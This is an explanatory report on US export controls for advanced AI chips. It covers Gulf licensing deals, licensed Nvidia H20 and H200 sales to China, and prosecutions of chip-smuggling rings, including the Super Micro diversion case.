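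In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the UAE and the United States agreed on a framework for AI cooperation and announced a planned 5-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary plan to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. The UAE in turn promised to finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE, and to align its security rules with American ones.

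The first licenses for Gulf companies under the new approach came in November 2025, when the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. That limit was about a third of what G42 would have received each year under the reported plan, though in raw speed it was still close to 90,000 H100-equivalents per company. The department made the approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements.

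The UAE gained a further advantage in July 2026. BIS moved it out of group D:4 and into the friendlier group A:5, as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out. A country in A:5 would normally pass the destination test, but BIS kept the license requirement for the UAE and exempted only approved buyers:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
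- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until April 6, 2027.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

BIS set no quantity limit for these buyers. Other companies in the UAE may ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary is supposed to decide within 30 days, after consulting the State Department and the national security adviser. G42 and Core42 will have to apply to keep their status if they do not become US companies by April 6, 2027. BIS also said it would look favorably on license applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company.

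BIS justified this treatment by citing the UAE's own export controls, its military partnership with the United States, the US export control officer based there, and Emirati investment in the United States, which BIS valued at over $1 trillion. The UAE's wealth helped it mainly through a political agreement that took years to reach and came with conditions on security and ownership. Saudi Arabia received no comparable exemption in the July rule, so Humain still needed licenses.

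### Affiliates of listed companies

Ownership matters differently for the Entity List. A listed company can have dozens of subsidiaries, and BIS has traditionally treated each separately incorporated one as unlisted unless the list names it. A listed company could therefore create a new subsidiary and buy through it.

BIS tried to end this practice on September 30, 2025 with the Affiliates Rule. The rule automatically applies the restrictions to any company in which listed organizations together own at least 50%, directly or indirectly, according to the Federal Register (2025). A joint venture is covered, for example, if one listed company owns 30% of it and another owns 20%. A company half-owned by that joint venture is covered as well.

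The rule was in force for about six weeks. After Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed on a trade truce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it from November 10, 2025, and scheduled it to return automatically a year later. On November 9, 2026, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until January 10, 2027. Unless BIS acts again, the rule will take effect when the suspension ends. China announced the same day as the extension that it would continue to suspend its own export controls on 16 US organizations for two months, to carry out what the two sides had agreed in their eighth round of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) also treats the American extension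 as part of the truce.

The suspension probably matters less than it seems to for the most powerful AI chips, because the headquarters test already covers a Chinese company's subsidiaries, listed or not. The Affiliates Rule would add some joint ventures that have no Chinese ultimate parent. It would also cover goods that the chip thresholds leave out, such as network equipment, ordinary processors and weaker graphics cards. Most listed Chinese companies need a license to buy these goods, but their unlisted subsidiaries often don't. BIS estimated that suspending the rule for a year would mean only 245 fewer license applications, a figure that leaves out buyers that would have given up without applying.

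### Objections, and the US reply about diversion

Malaysia has the most to lose from the November 2026 rule. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021 and has approved 117 projects. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on November 18 that operators should comply and that clear rules would help investors. But he wanted the United States to clarify how licensing would work and what services data centers could offer to third parties. He did not know how the rule would affect companies' financing. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported similar calls for guidance and support for companies.

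Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has been more critical. On December 6 he said that the restrictions could affect tens of thousands of workers and that Malaysia was still negotiating, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026). He had already raised the matter with Singapore's prime minister and hoped to discuss it with Indonesia's president, because a common position among Southeast Asian countries would strengthen their case. The Straits Times also reported that Anwar accepts the US rule for American firms but objects to applying it to investors from other countries. Singapore said less in public. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reported that it was reviewing the rule.

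The US counters that chips sent to these five countries are too likely to end up with someone else, a risk the Bureau of Industry and Security described as unacceptable. Johari answered that Malaysia had received no evidence of data center tenants re-exporting chips in violation of US rules. "We cannot simply accuse," he said, and asked for names and shipping documents. However, Malaysia was investigating the local unit of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. The US suspects Megaspeed of helping to evade the controls, which the company denies.

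Two weeks later, Johari said Malaysian authorities were struggling to enforce the new rules because they lacked proper records of who the chip customers were, and Malaysia asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). This weakens his earlier argument, because a government that doesn't know who has the chips is unlikely to notice when they leave, so its lack of evidence is a poor guide to how many have left.

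Chip makers have disputed the risk too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, overstated the case in May 2025 when he said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips, and pointed out that the company's newest systems weigh nearly two tons. Later that year, a Texas businessman pleaded guilty to smuggling H100s and H200s. Nvidia also argues that buyers in friendly countries will eventually buy Chinese chips if they can't rely on American ones. That depends on Chinese companies having enough good chips to export, and until they do, a Malaysian company that can't get a license has few alternatives.

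A better objection is that the exemption for American companies depends on the owner's nationality, which is only a rough guide to how well it will keep chips from leaving a warehouse in Johor. A Malaysian operator now needs a license even if it is careful, while a careless American operator can buy without one as long as its supplier files reports. BIS can defend the distinction because it can investigate and punish a company with headquarters in the United States much more easily than one abroad.

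The United States has less power over foreign governments, so it has turned to trade pressure. BIS said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions as well as tighter chip controls. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has stressed that his country's exports to the United States are worth 100 billion ringgit.

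## Licensed sales to China: the H20 and the H200

Companies in China face the strictest US rules, but since mid-2025 the Trump administration has been willing to license sales of two Nvidia chips to them, first the H20 and then the much faster H200, in return for part of the proceeds. Few of either chip have reached mainland China, mainly because the Chinese government has discouraged or blocked the purchases.

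### The H20 and the 15% share

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025. That month, BIS began to require a license, and sales stopped. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent months lobbying against the requirement. According to Fortune (2025), he and other technology leaders argued that such limits hurt American competitiveness. In July, after Huang met Trump at the White House, the administration promised to grant licenses.

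In August, The New York Times (2025) reported that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 to China in exchange for export licenses. The agreement had a weak legal basis. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the chip controls, forbids fees for license applications. The administration presented the payment as a deal the companies had accepted, and Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had not published any regulation requiring it.

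By then China had begun to discourage purchases. On July 31 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained "backdoors" that would let outsiders track it or switch it off. The regulator cited calls in Congress for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that the H20 had backdoors. Bloomberg reported in August that officials had urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September, according to the Financial Times, the regulator told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker Nvidia chip that needed no US license.

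Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, roughly 1% of what it had sold in the quarter that ended six months earlier. Fifteen percent of $50 million would be about $7.5 million.

### The H200 and the 25% charge

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China. He excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and the coming Rubin generation (Boak, 2025). The US government would receive a 25% share.

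This time the administration gave the charge a firmer legal basis. On January 14, 2026, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow class of advanced chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. He exempted chips for American data centers and several other domestic uses, so the tariff falls mainly on chips passing through the country.

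H200s sold to China would not normally pass through the United States, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The rule that BIS issued the next day does not mention the charge, but it makes the detour necessary. Only exports from the United States qualify for the easier license review, and a laboratory must test the chips there before they leave. Each chip therefore crosses the Pacific twice, and the government collects its 25% when the chip enters the United States. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes the same route. The detour makes the charge a duty on imports, which the Constitution allows, instead of a tax on exports. A court might still look at the substance of the arrangement, but Nvidia, the company best placed to sue, wanted the sales.

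### The conditions of the January 2026 rule

Under case-by-case review, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can still refuse any application, and applicants that do not meet the rule's conditions remain subject to the presumption of denial. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year.

The easier review covers only buyers in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau. Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere still face the presumption of denial, so a Beijing company has a better chance of getting H200s for a data center at home than for one in Singapore.

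To protect American buyers, the exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any existing or new order from a US customer for its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. It must also certify that making chips for China will not use factory capacity that would otherwise supply the United States. These promises are demanding for a company with a long backlog, and they are hard for an outsider to check because they depend on what Nvidia would otherwise have asked TSMC to make.

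There is also a cap on quantity, which BIS measures in TPP:

The total processing performance (TPP) of a product exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the TPP of the same product shipped to US customers for use in the United States.

Every H200 has the same TPP, so this limit allows one chip for China for every two sold in the United States. To send 750,000 H200s to China, Nvidia would need to have shipped 1.5 million to American customers. BIS counts American shipments from the product's launch to the date of the application, so the allowance grows as a chip ages. It is largest for a chip that American buyers have already bought in large numbers and are starting to replace.

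BIS can disqualify a testing laboratory at any time, which suspends the easier review for every exporter using it until they find another.

The remaining conditions concern who will use the chips. The exporter has to confirm that they are not for military, intelligence or weapons work and that no company on the Entity List is a party to the sale. Since a Chinese cloud company could meet both conditions and then rent the chips to a weapons laboratory, BIS added requirements on remote access:

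- The buyer must have procedures for checking its customers, and the exporter must describe them to BIS along with the buyer's physical security.
- The exporter must list any intended cloud customers that are located or headquartered in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela.
- A buyer that rents out computing power may not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to users that the application did not name, unless BIS agrees.

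Read literally, the last of these would stop a cloud company such as Alibaba from publishing the weights of a model it had trained on licensed H200s. Alibaba has published the weights of many of its models. BIS probably could not detect most violations, because Nvidia has to get the information about remote users from the buyer, and American officials cannot inspect the buyer's servers without the host government's cooperation.

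### Who received approval

By May 2026, the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, put the cap at 75,000 chips per company and reported that Lenovo and Foxconn could act as distributors. James puts the cap at up to 100,000. *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that ZTE, which pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally shipping American goods to Iran, also received permission in July.

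Some of the lesser-known companies that BIS cleared have raised doubts about how carefully it checked them. One is New Matrix, which was cleared to build H200s into servers. *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026), the Turkish version of a New York Times investigation, describes its registered address in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing as an empty gray shell, with wires hanging where the lights should be. The company was 17 months old and was not listed in the building's directory. According to *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026), Chinese corporate records linked its owners to Wise Road, a private equity fund that the United States put on its trade blacklist in 2024. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front for companies connected to the fund, but *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」* (彭, 2026) notes that this is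 conjecture, which no government has confirmed.

The same newspaper had reported in September on another approved company, Maginfra, whose registered address was also an empty office. Maginfra shared patents and staff with Inspur, a server maker that the United States blacklisted in 2023 for supporting the Chinese military, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai fantomcégek jutottak Nvidia AI-chipekhez* (2026). The article puts the number of licensed companies at about two dozen.

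An empty office is weak evidence by itself, since a young company may register one address and build servers at another. The links to blacklisted organizations are more troubling. The January conditions exclude companies on the Entity List, but not companies that share owners or staff with them. BIS therefore has to catch these links when it reviews an application. The number of chips New Matrix received, if any, is not public.

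The staff reviewing H200 sales may also have been under pressure to approve them. Anonymous sources told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, pushed staff to speed up approvals and in some cases told them to approve sales over other departments' objections (relayed in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*). Other departments normally take part in these decisions because they may know things about a buyer that the Commerce Department does not.

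### What was sold

In January 2026, Chinese officials approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Reuters' *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports, sources say*. But on February 24, David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told a House committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

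Nearly five months later, on July 14, Kessler testified that there had still been only "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) shows that he was counting Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

Deliveries picked up in August, when ByteDance and Tencent received chips under Chinese import licenses granted case by case. James reported that most of the chips the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* noted that Hong Kong, the obvious place for them, lacked the electricity to run them.

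On November 17 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, gave the first substantial sales figure. Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-family chips, which include the H200, in the quarter ended October 25, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was about 2% of the company's revenue for the quarter. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, the sales would amount to about 80,000 H200s. The tariff would have raised around $600 million if customs valued the chips at their sale price.

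This fits Reuters' report earlier that month that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. It does not fit what two people told Reuters, that about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong until Beijing let them into the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). If Nvidia's $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000, they would have cost $4,000 each, far below any plausible price. And since Kessler had counted very few chips in Hong Kong in July, nearly all of them would have had to arrive in under four months. Nvidia's own figure is the safer guide to what it sold, because the stockpile may include chips it had delivered but not yet recorded as sales, or the sources may have been wrong about the stockpile's size.

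Kress also announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not explain why, but Beijing's refusal to admit more chips would have been reason enough. Huang had also resigned the week before, and Nvidia's China business was under heavy scrutiny in Washington.

### Two governments have to agree

A licensed sale requires a willing seller, a willing buyer, a US export license and Chinese import approval. In the spring of 2025, Chinese companies wanted H20s, but the US government stopped the sales. From that August, the US government was willing to allow H20 sales, but the Chinese government would not accept them. The same was true of the H200 for most of 2026. ByteDance and Alibaba had the money to buy the chips throughout these restrictions.

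Beijing's main reason is that it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth* describes a compromise in which a few important AI developers may buy H200s while the government keeps pressing for self-sufficiency. The Information reported in July, according to AsiaOne, that officials had offered Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek limited numbers for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and wanted them to run their finished models on Chinese processors. Beijing would then get American chips for training, which Chinese chips do worst, and keep the rest of the market for its own manufacturers. The American terms may also have deterred Beijing. Abdullahi's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* names the licensing conditions and the routing of chips through the United States as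 obstacles.

US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so shipping a chip there uses up its US export license. The chip still needs Chinese permission to enter the mainland, because China treats Hong Kong as a separate customs territory.

A low number of licensed H200s in China is therefore weak evidence of how strict US controls were, because in 2026 Washington had licensed far more than Beijing would let in. The two policies are not independent, though. Beijing has watched the United States ban a chip, allow it and then attach new terms, so it has good reason not to rely on the next chip.

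### Arguments over the sales

Supporters of licensed sales point first to revenue. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that China brought in 13% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, and that Huang said in April 2026 that "to concede that market" would be a disservice to the United States. Newsday reported that Nvidia also told the Associated Press the sales would support American jobs and manufacturing. The revenue argument is weaker now than it was in 2024. When Kress announced the halt, she said demand for newer chips would make up for the lost sales, which suggests that Nvidia can earn nearly as much without China.

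The strategic argument for the sales is that Chinese developers who use Nvidia chips also write their programs for Nvidia's software, which makes it harder for Chinese chipmakers to win them over. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. This works only if American chips displace Chinese ones, but Beijing decides how many come in and has tried to admit just enough to fill the gaps in domestic supply. The sales are therefore unlikely to take much business from Chinese manufacturers, though they may keep some programmers used to Nvidia's software, particularly those who train large models.

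Opponents object that each H200 adds to China's computing power, and the 25% payment to the US Treasury does not reduce that addition. An H200's raw speed matches an H100's, so ten full allowances of 75,000 chips would come to 750,000 H100-equivalents, about 5% of the world's stock of AI chips at the start of 2026. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that the sales would triple the AI computing power China adds in the following year, according to The Machine Herald (2026).

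The chips sold amount to about a tenth of this, but the American license terms would have allowed the rest, so the United States was relying on China's restraint. Nvidia's decision to stop shipping does not affect chips it has already shipped. If the Hong Kong stockpile is anywhere near as large as Reuters reported, Beijing could add several hundred thousand H200s to the mainland's supply by approving their import.

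The GAIN AI Act, which the Senate added to its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025, would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to US customers before selling them to China and other countries under an arms embargo. The New York Times (2025) had reported in September that Nvidia opposed the idea and argued that its sales to China did not deprive American customers of anything. Congress dropped the provision from the final bill in December. The supply certifications in BIS's January rule address part of the same concern, but they let the exporter judge whether any US customers are waiting, whereas the bill would have given American buyers a chance to claim the chips themselves.

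## How restricted chips have been smuggled into China

On December 8, 2025, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a smuggling ring that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s without licenses. The same day, Trump announced that Nvidia would be allowed to sell H200s to approved customers in China. Many of the ring's chips were H200s, as the business magazine The Wire China pointed out.

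The crime in such cases is usually the unlicensed export, re-export or transfer. US rules also forbid knowingly reselling an illegally exported chip, even inside China. But resellers there are hard for American courts to reach, so US prosecutors mostly pursue the sellers, brokers and shippers who got the chips into China. Most of what is known about smuggling comes from indictments and complaints, which are only accusations until a defendant pleads guilty or a jury convicts.

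### The route of a diverted server

Smugglers first order servers through a buyer that seems to need no export license. In the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), prosecutors allege that two men used their Tampa company, Janford Realtor, to buy Nvidia chips from an electronics supplier in Alabama and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Prosecutors say the company never took part in a real estate deal, despite its name.

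Sellers normally ask who will use the servers, so smugglers have to lie. In October 2023 Tommy Shad English of Atlanta, claiming to act for a company in Thailand, ordered 750 servers from a California hardware company for about $170 million. He signed a certificate that they were not bound for China, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. Four months earlier, an associate had told him in a group chat that "they" needed more details about his company, its customers and its revenue. English replied, "I'm not breaking my back. I fake these weeks ago." Such certificates depend on the buyer's honesty, but prosecutors can later use a false one as evidence.

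Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore come up repeatedly as transit countries. Until November 2026, local companies could in practice buy AI chips without a license, so export papers naming one gave US customs officers no obvious reason to stop the shipment. The chips then left for China from a foreign port, where US customs had no control over them.

Some smugglers also disguised the goods. In the December 2025 case, which investigators called Operation Gatekeeper, prosecutors allege that people working for Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, removed Nvidia's labels from chips at American warehouses. They allegedly replaced them with labels for "Sandkyan", a company that did not exist. The export papers described the chips as generic computer parts, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

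The payments are harder to disguise. ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, California, made at least 21 shipments to freight forwarders and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia, but its payments came from companies in Hong Kong and China and not from any of the recipients. One of those companies paid $1 million in January 2024, according to the Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* (2025). Customs officers see the address on a shipment and banks see where the money comes from, but neither usually sees both. The alleged exports had gone on for nearly three years by the time investigators connected the two and made arrests.

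Prosecutors have disclosed the least about the final sale. Brokers with customers in China take over the goods, but the Justice Department's announcements of these cases do not name those customers.

### The Super Micro case

The largest case concerns Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California server builder. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people connected with the company: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member who led business development; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer".

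According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers that were really for customers in China. Prosecutors identify the company only as Company-1. According to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026), it bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, or 5% of Super Micro's revenue in those years.

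Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors allege that Company-1 had a logistics firm repack the servers in unmarked boxes and send them to China. The servers contained H100s, H200s and B200s, and nobody involved had a license to send them to China.

The $2.5 billion is the value of everything Company-1 bought. The Justice Department specifies how much reached China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when the defendants allegedly diverted servers worth at least $510 million. If a server with eight chips sold for $300,000, that would be about 1,700 servers and 13,600 chips in roughly three weeks. The timing may be linked to the AI Diffusion Rule. Until BIS abandoned the rule on May 13, exporters had reason to expect that sales to a company like Company-1 would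 soon need a license.

Super Micro's compliance team became suspicious as Company-1's orders grew, and it put shipments on hold and began audits, according to a summary of the indictment in Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Prosecutors say Chang also arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data center space for the servers it was buying. If this is true, the compliance team was trying to stop sales that a co-founder and board member wanted, which would have been difficult in any company.

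The Department of Justice alleges that the real servers had already gone to China, so the defendants set out thousands of non-working replicas for auditors to see at places where Company-1 was supposedly storing its purchases. Super Micro's auditors visited one warehouse in August 2025, and some of the same replicas were there again for a Commerce Department inspection in December. Before that inspection, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes. Prosecutors say Sun made false statements to the Commerce officer during the inspection.

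This method can fool an inspector who counts boxes and reads serial numbers, but it is much harder to fake a server that is switched on and working. The Justice Department has not said whether the Commerce officer was fooled, but prosecutors filed the indictment three months later.

Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1, 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling billions of dollars* reported that Sun did the same at that hearing and that the court released Liaw on a $5 million bond. On October 8, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The fourth count, on obstruction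 of justice, was not among the charges prosecutors announced in March.

Sun pleaded guilty under a deal with prosecutors, and the court will sentence him in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Chang has not appeared in court. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that the court moved the start of Liaw's trial from November 2, 2026, to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to his defense. Sun could therefore testify against Liaw before his own sentencing, although a plea deal alone does not mean he has agreed to.

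Sun's plea establishes that he conspired with someone to send servers to China illegally, but not that Liaw or Chang took part. No court has confirmed the $2.5 billion or $510 million figures.

Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, said he was "deeply saddened and shocked" and argued that the three men had deceived the company. Its independent directors opened an investigation, and in August 2026 the company said its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme. Super Micro may well have been a victim, but it also stood to lose business if it looked too closely at Company-1, one of its best customers.

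### Other prosecutions

None of the other cases is nearly as large. The biggest in the table is in Singapore, where prosecutors charged three men with fraud in February 2025 for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. They used fraud charges because Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said that Dell and Supermicro had supplied the servers, which probably contained Nvidia chips, and that the servers had then gone to Malaysia, though he did not know whether they had stayed there.

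| Case | Chips | Value | Route | How it was exposed or stopped | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper (Hao Global) | H100s and H200s | At least $160 million, including attempted exports | US warehouses to China, Hong Kong and elsewhere | Federal agents detained and seized goods | Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025; two other men pleaded not guilty |
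| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s exported; H100s and H200s stopped | Over $3.89 million received from China | Malaysia and Thailand | Agents stopped two of four exports | Four people charged in November 2025 |
| ALX Solutions | Chips including H100s | Tens of millions of dollars | Singapore and Malaysia | Investigators compared export and payment records, then searched the office | Two people charged in August 2025 |
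| The 750-server order | Controlled chips in 600 of the servers | About $170 million, never completed | Thailand | The seller and the chip designer checked the buyer | Three people charged in March 2026 |
| Singapore | Probably Nvidia chips, in Dell and Supermicro servers | About $390 million | Singapore to Malaysia, then unknown | Anonymous tip | Three men charged in February 2025 |

GMA News' *Two Chinese nationals in California accused of illegally shipping Nvidia AI chips* reported that the chips ALX Solutions exported included H100s, though the Justice Department did not name the chips.

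Alan Hao Hsu, the Texas businessman who owned Hao Global, admitted to smuggling and unlawful exports. He and the company had received more than $50 million in transfers from China. The accusations against Gong and Benlin Yuan are less well established. Prosecutors allege that Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a large Beijing technology company, recruited people to inspect the relabeled chips and agreed to tell them not to mention China. After federal agents detained some of the equipment, he allegedly discussed what story his company could tell to get it back.

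In the Janford case, agents intervened only after the 400 A100s had reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. They then stopped 50 H200s and ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s.

The 750-server order is the clearest example of private companies stopping a sale. In January 2024, after paying more than $20 million toward the order, English asked the seller to add two associates, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly, to an email about the compliance review. The seller noticed that Zheng's company was in China and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied in. The company that designed the chips then tried and failed to verify the user in Thailand, and the sale never went through.

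After this refusal, in April 2024, English allegedly tried to order another 500 servers from the same seller in the name of a second Thai company. That sale also failed, but the group had already begun looking for partners. When Kelly drafted a message that mentioned customers in China, Zheng told him in capital letters to leave China out. The three remained free until March 2026, about two years after the first order fell through.

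Prosecutors have also brought one case involving 130 servers in Taiwan and another involving 917 servers. In early October 2026, US prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China, Constantin reported.

Adding up the values in these cases would give a poor estimate of how much reached China. Operation Gatekeeper's $160 million includes failed exports, the 750 servers never left the seller, and the Singapore servers may have stayed in Malaysia. The total would also leave out undetected schemes.

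In these cases, the buyer on paper is almost always a company with no real use for the chips, and the goods usually pass through Southeast Asia. Where prosecutors have traced the money, it comes from China or Hong Kong. These similarities may partly reflect which smugglers are easier to investigate. An exporter in Texas or California leaves customs filings and bank records in the United States, and agents can search its office. A Malaysian company that buys from a distributor in Singapore and ships to Hong Kong leaves them much less evidence to find. American front companies may therefore be more common in court cases than in the trade as a whole.

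### Who used the chips

Chinese procurement records reveal more about the final users than American court cases do. Universities, state research institutes and military units publish tenders and contract awards, some of which name the Nvidia chips the buyers want.

C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade using public records, examined contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 in *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026). It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million. The buyers were in cities including Beijing, Shanghai, Xiamen, Kunming, Changchun and Nanjing. The chips were often a small part of large orders covering many products, and the sellers were often regional resellers that Nvidia had not authorized. For example, a research institute under China's industry ministry bought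 four A100s from a subsidiary of Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-linked technology conglomerate. C4ADS found that the subsidiary was not an authorized Nvidia distributor.

Some of C4ADS's examples do not show a completed purchase of restricted chips. Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely, but had not yet awarded the contract. A Peking University medical project bought restricted networking equipment. C4ADS does not name the chips in a facial recognition server at Minzu University of China, which it lists mainly because of the government's record of using the technology against ethnic minorities.

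A university that bought an A100 or an A800 in 2025 may have received one that entered China legally, before BIS restricted it. Buying an H100 is stronger evidence of smuggling, because BIS restricted that chip before Nvidia began selling it in volume. Between November 2025 and May 2026, Tsinghua University in Beijing awarded contracts for chips including A100s and H100s, according to WireScreen, a firm that collects data on Chinese companies. Unless the suppliers failed to deliver, Tsinghua probably received H100s that someone had exported illegally.

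WireScreen also analyzed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies (Costello 2026). It found that the export controls had caused shortages and made buying harder, but had not cut off the Chinese military's access to Nvidia chips. Military units had tried to obtain these chips in about 500 cases, according to a New York Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*. The records cover 2019 to 2025, so some predate the controls, and some of the attempts may have failed.

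Some suppliers had business ties to Nvidia. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* counted contracts that Nvidia's partner companies in China had won from organizations on the Entity List, subsidiaries of sanctioned defense contractors, and buyers whose names were concealed in official records. These contracts may not have included Nvidia products, since the partners can sell many other products.

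The most detailed recent example is Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites. The United States put it on the Entity List in 2001. In October 2026, its management school bought two H200s from a little-known local company for 874,700 yuan, or about $130,000, according to a Reuters investigation in AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). The procurement record does not show where the supplier got them. Smugglers may have brought them in. Some licensed H200s had also reached China by then, so the two chips may have come from a licensed shipment and been sold to a buyer the license terms excluded.

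The university was renting H200s months before the first licensed deliveries in August. In January 2026, its cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts, each for access to servers with eight H200s, to fine-tune and train AI models. Those chips must have either entered China without a US license or been in a data center outside the mainland. Each contract cost about 441,000 yuan, roughly half what the university later paid for two chips. In April, another of its institutes rented at least 24 A100s for structural and fluid-dynamics simulations, which are standard tools in aircraft design.

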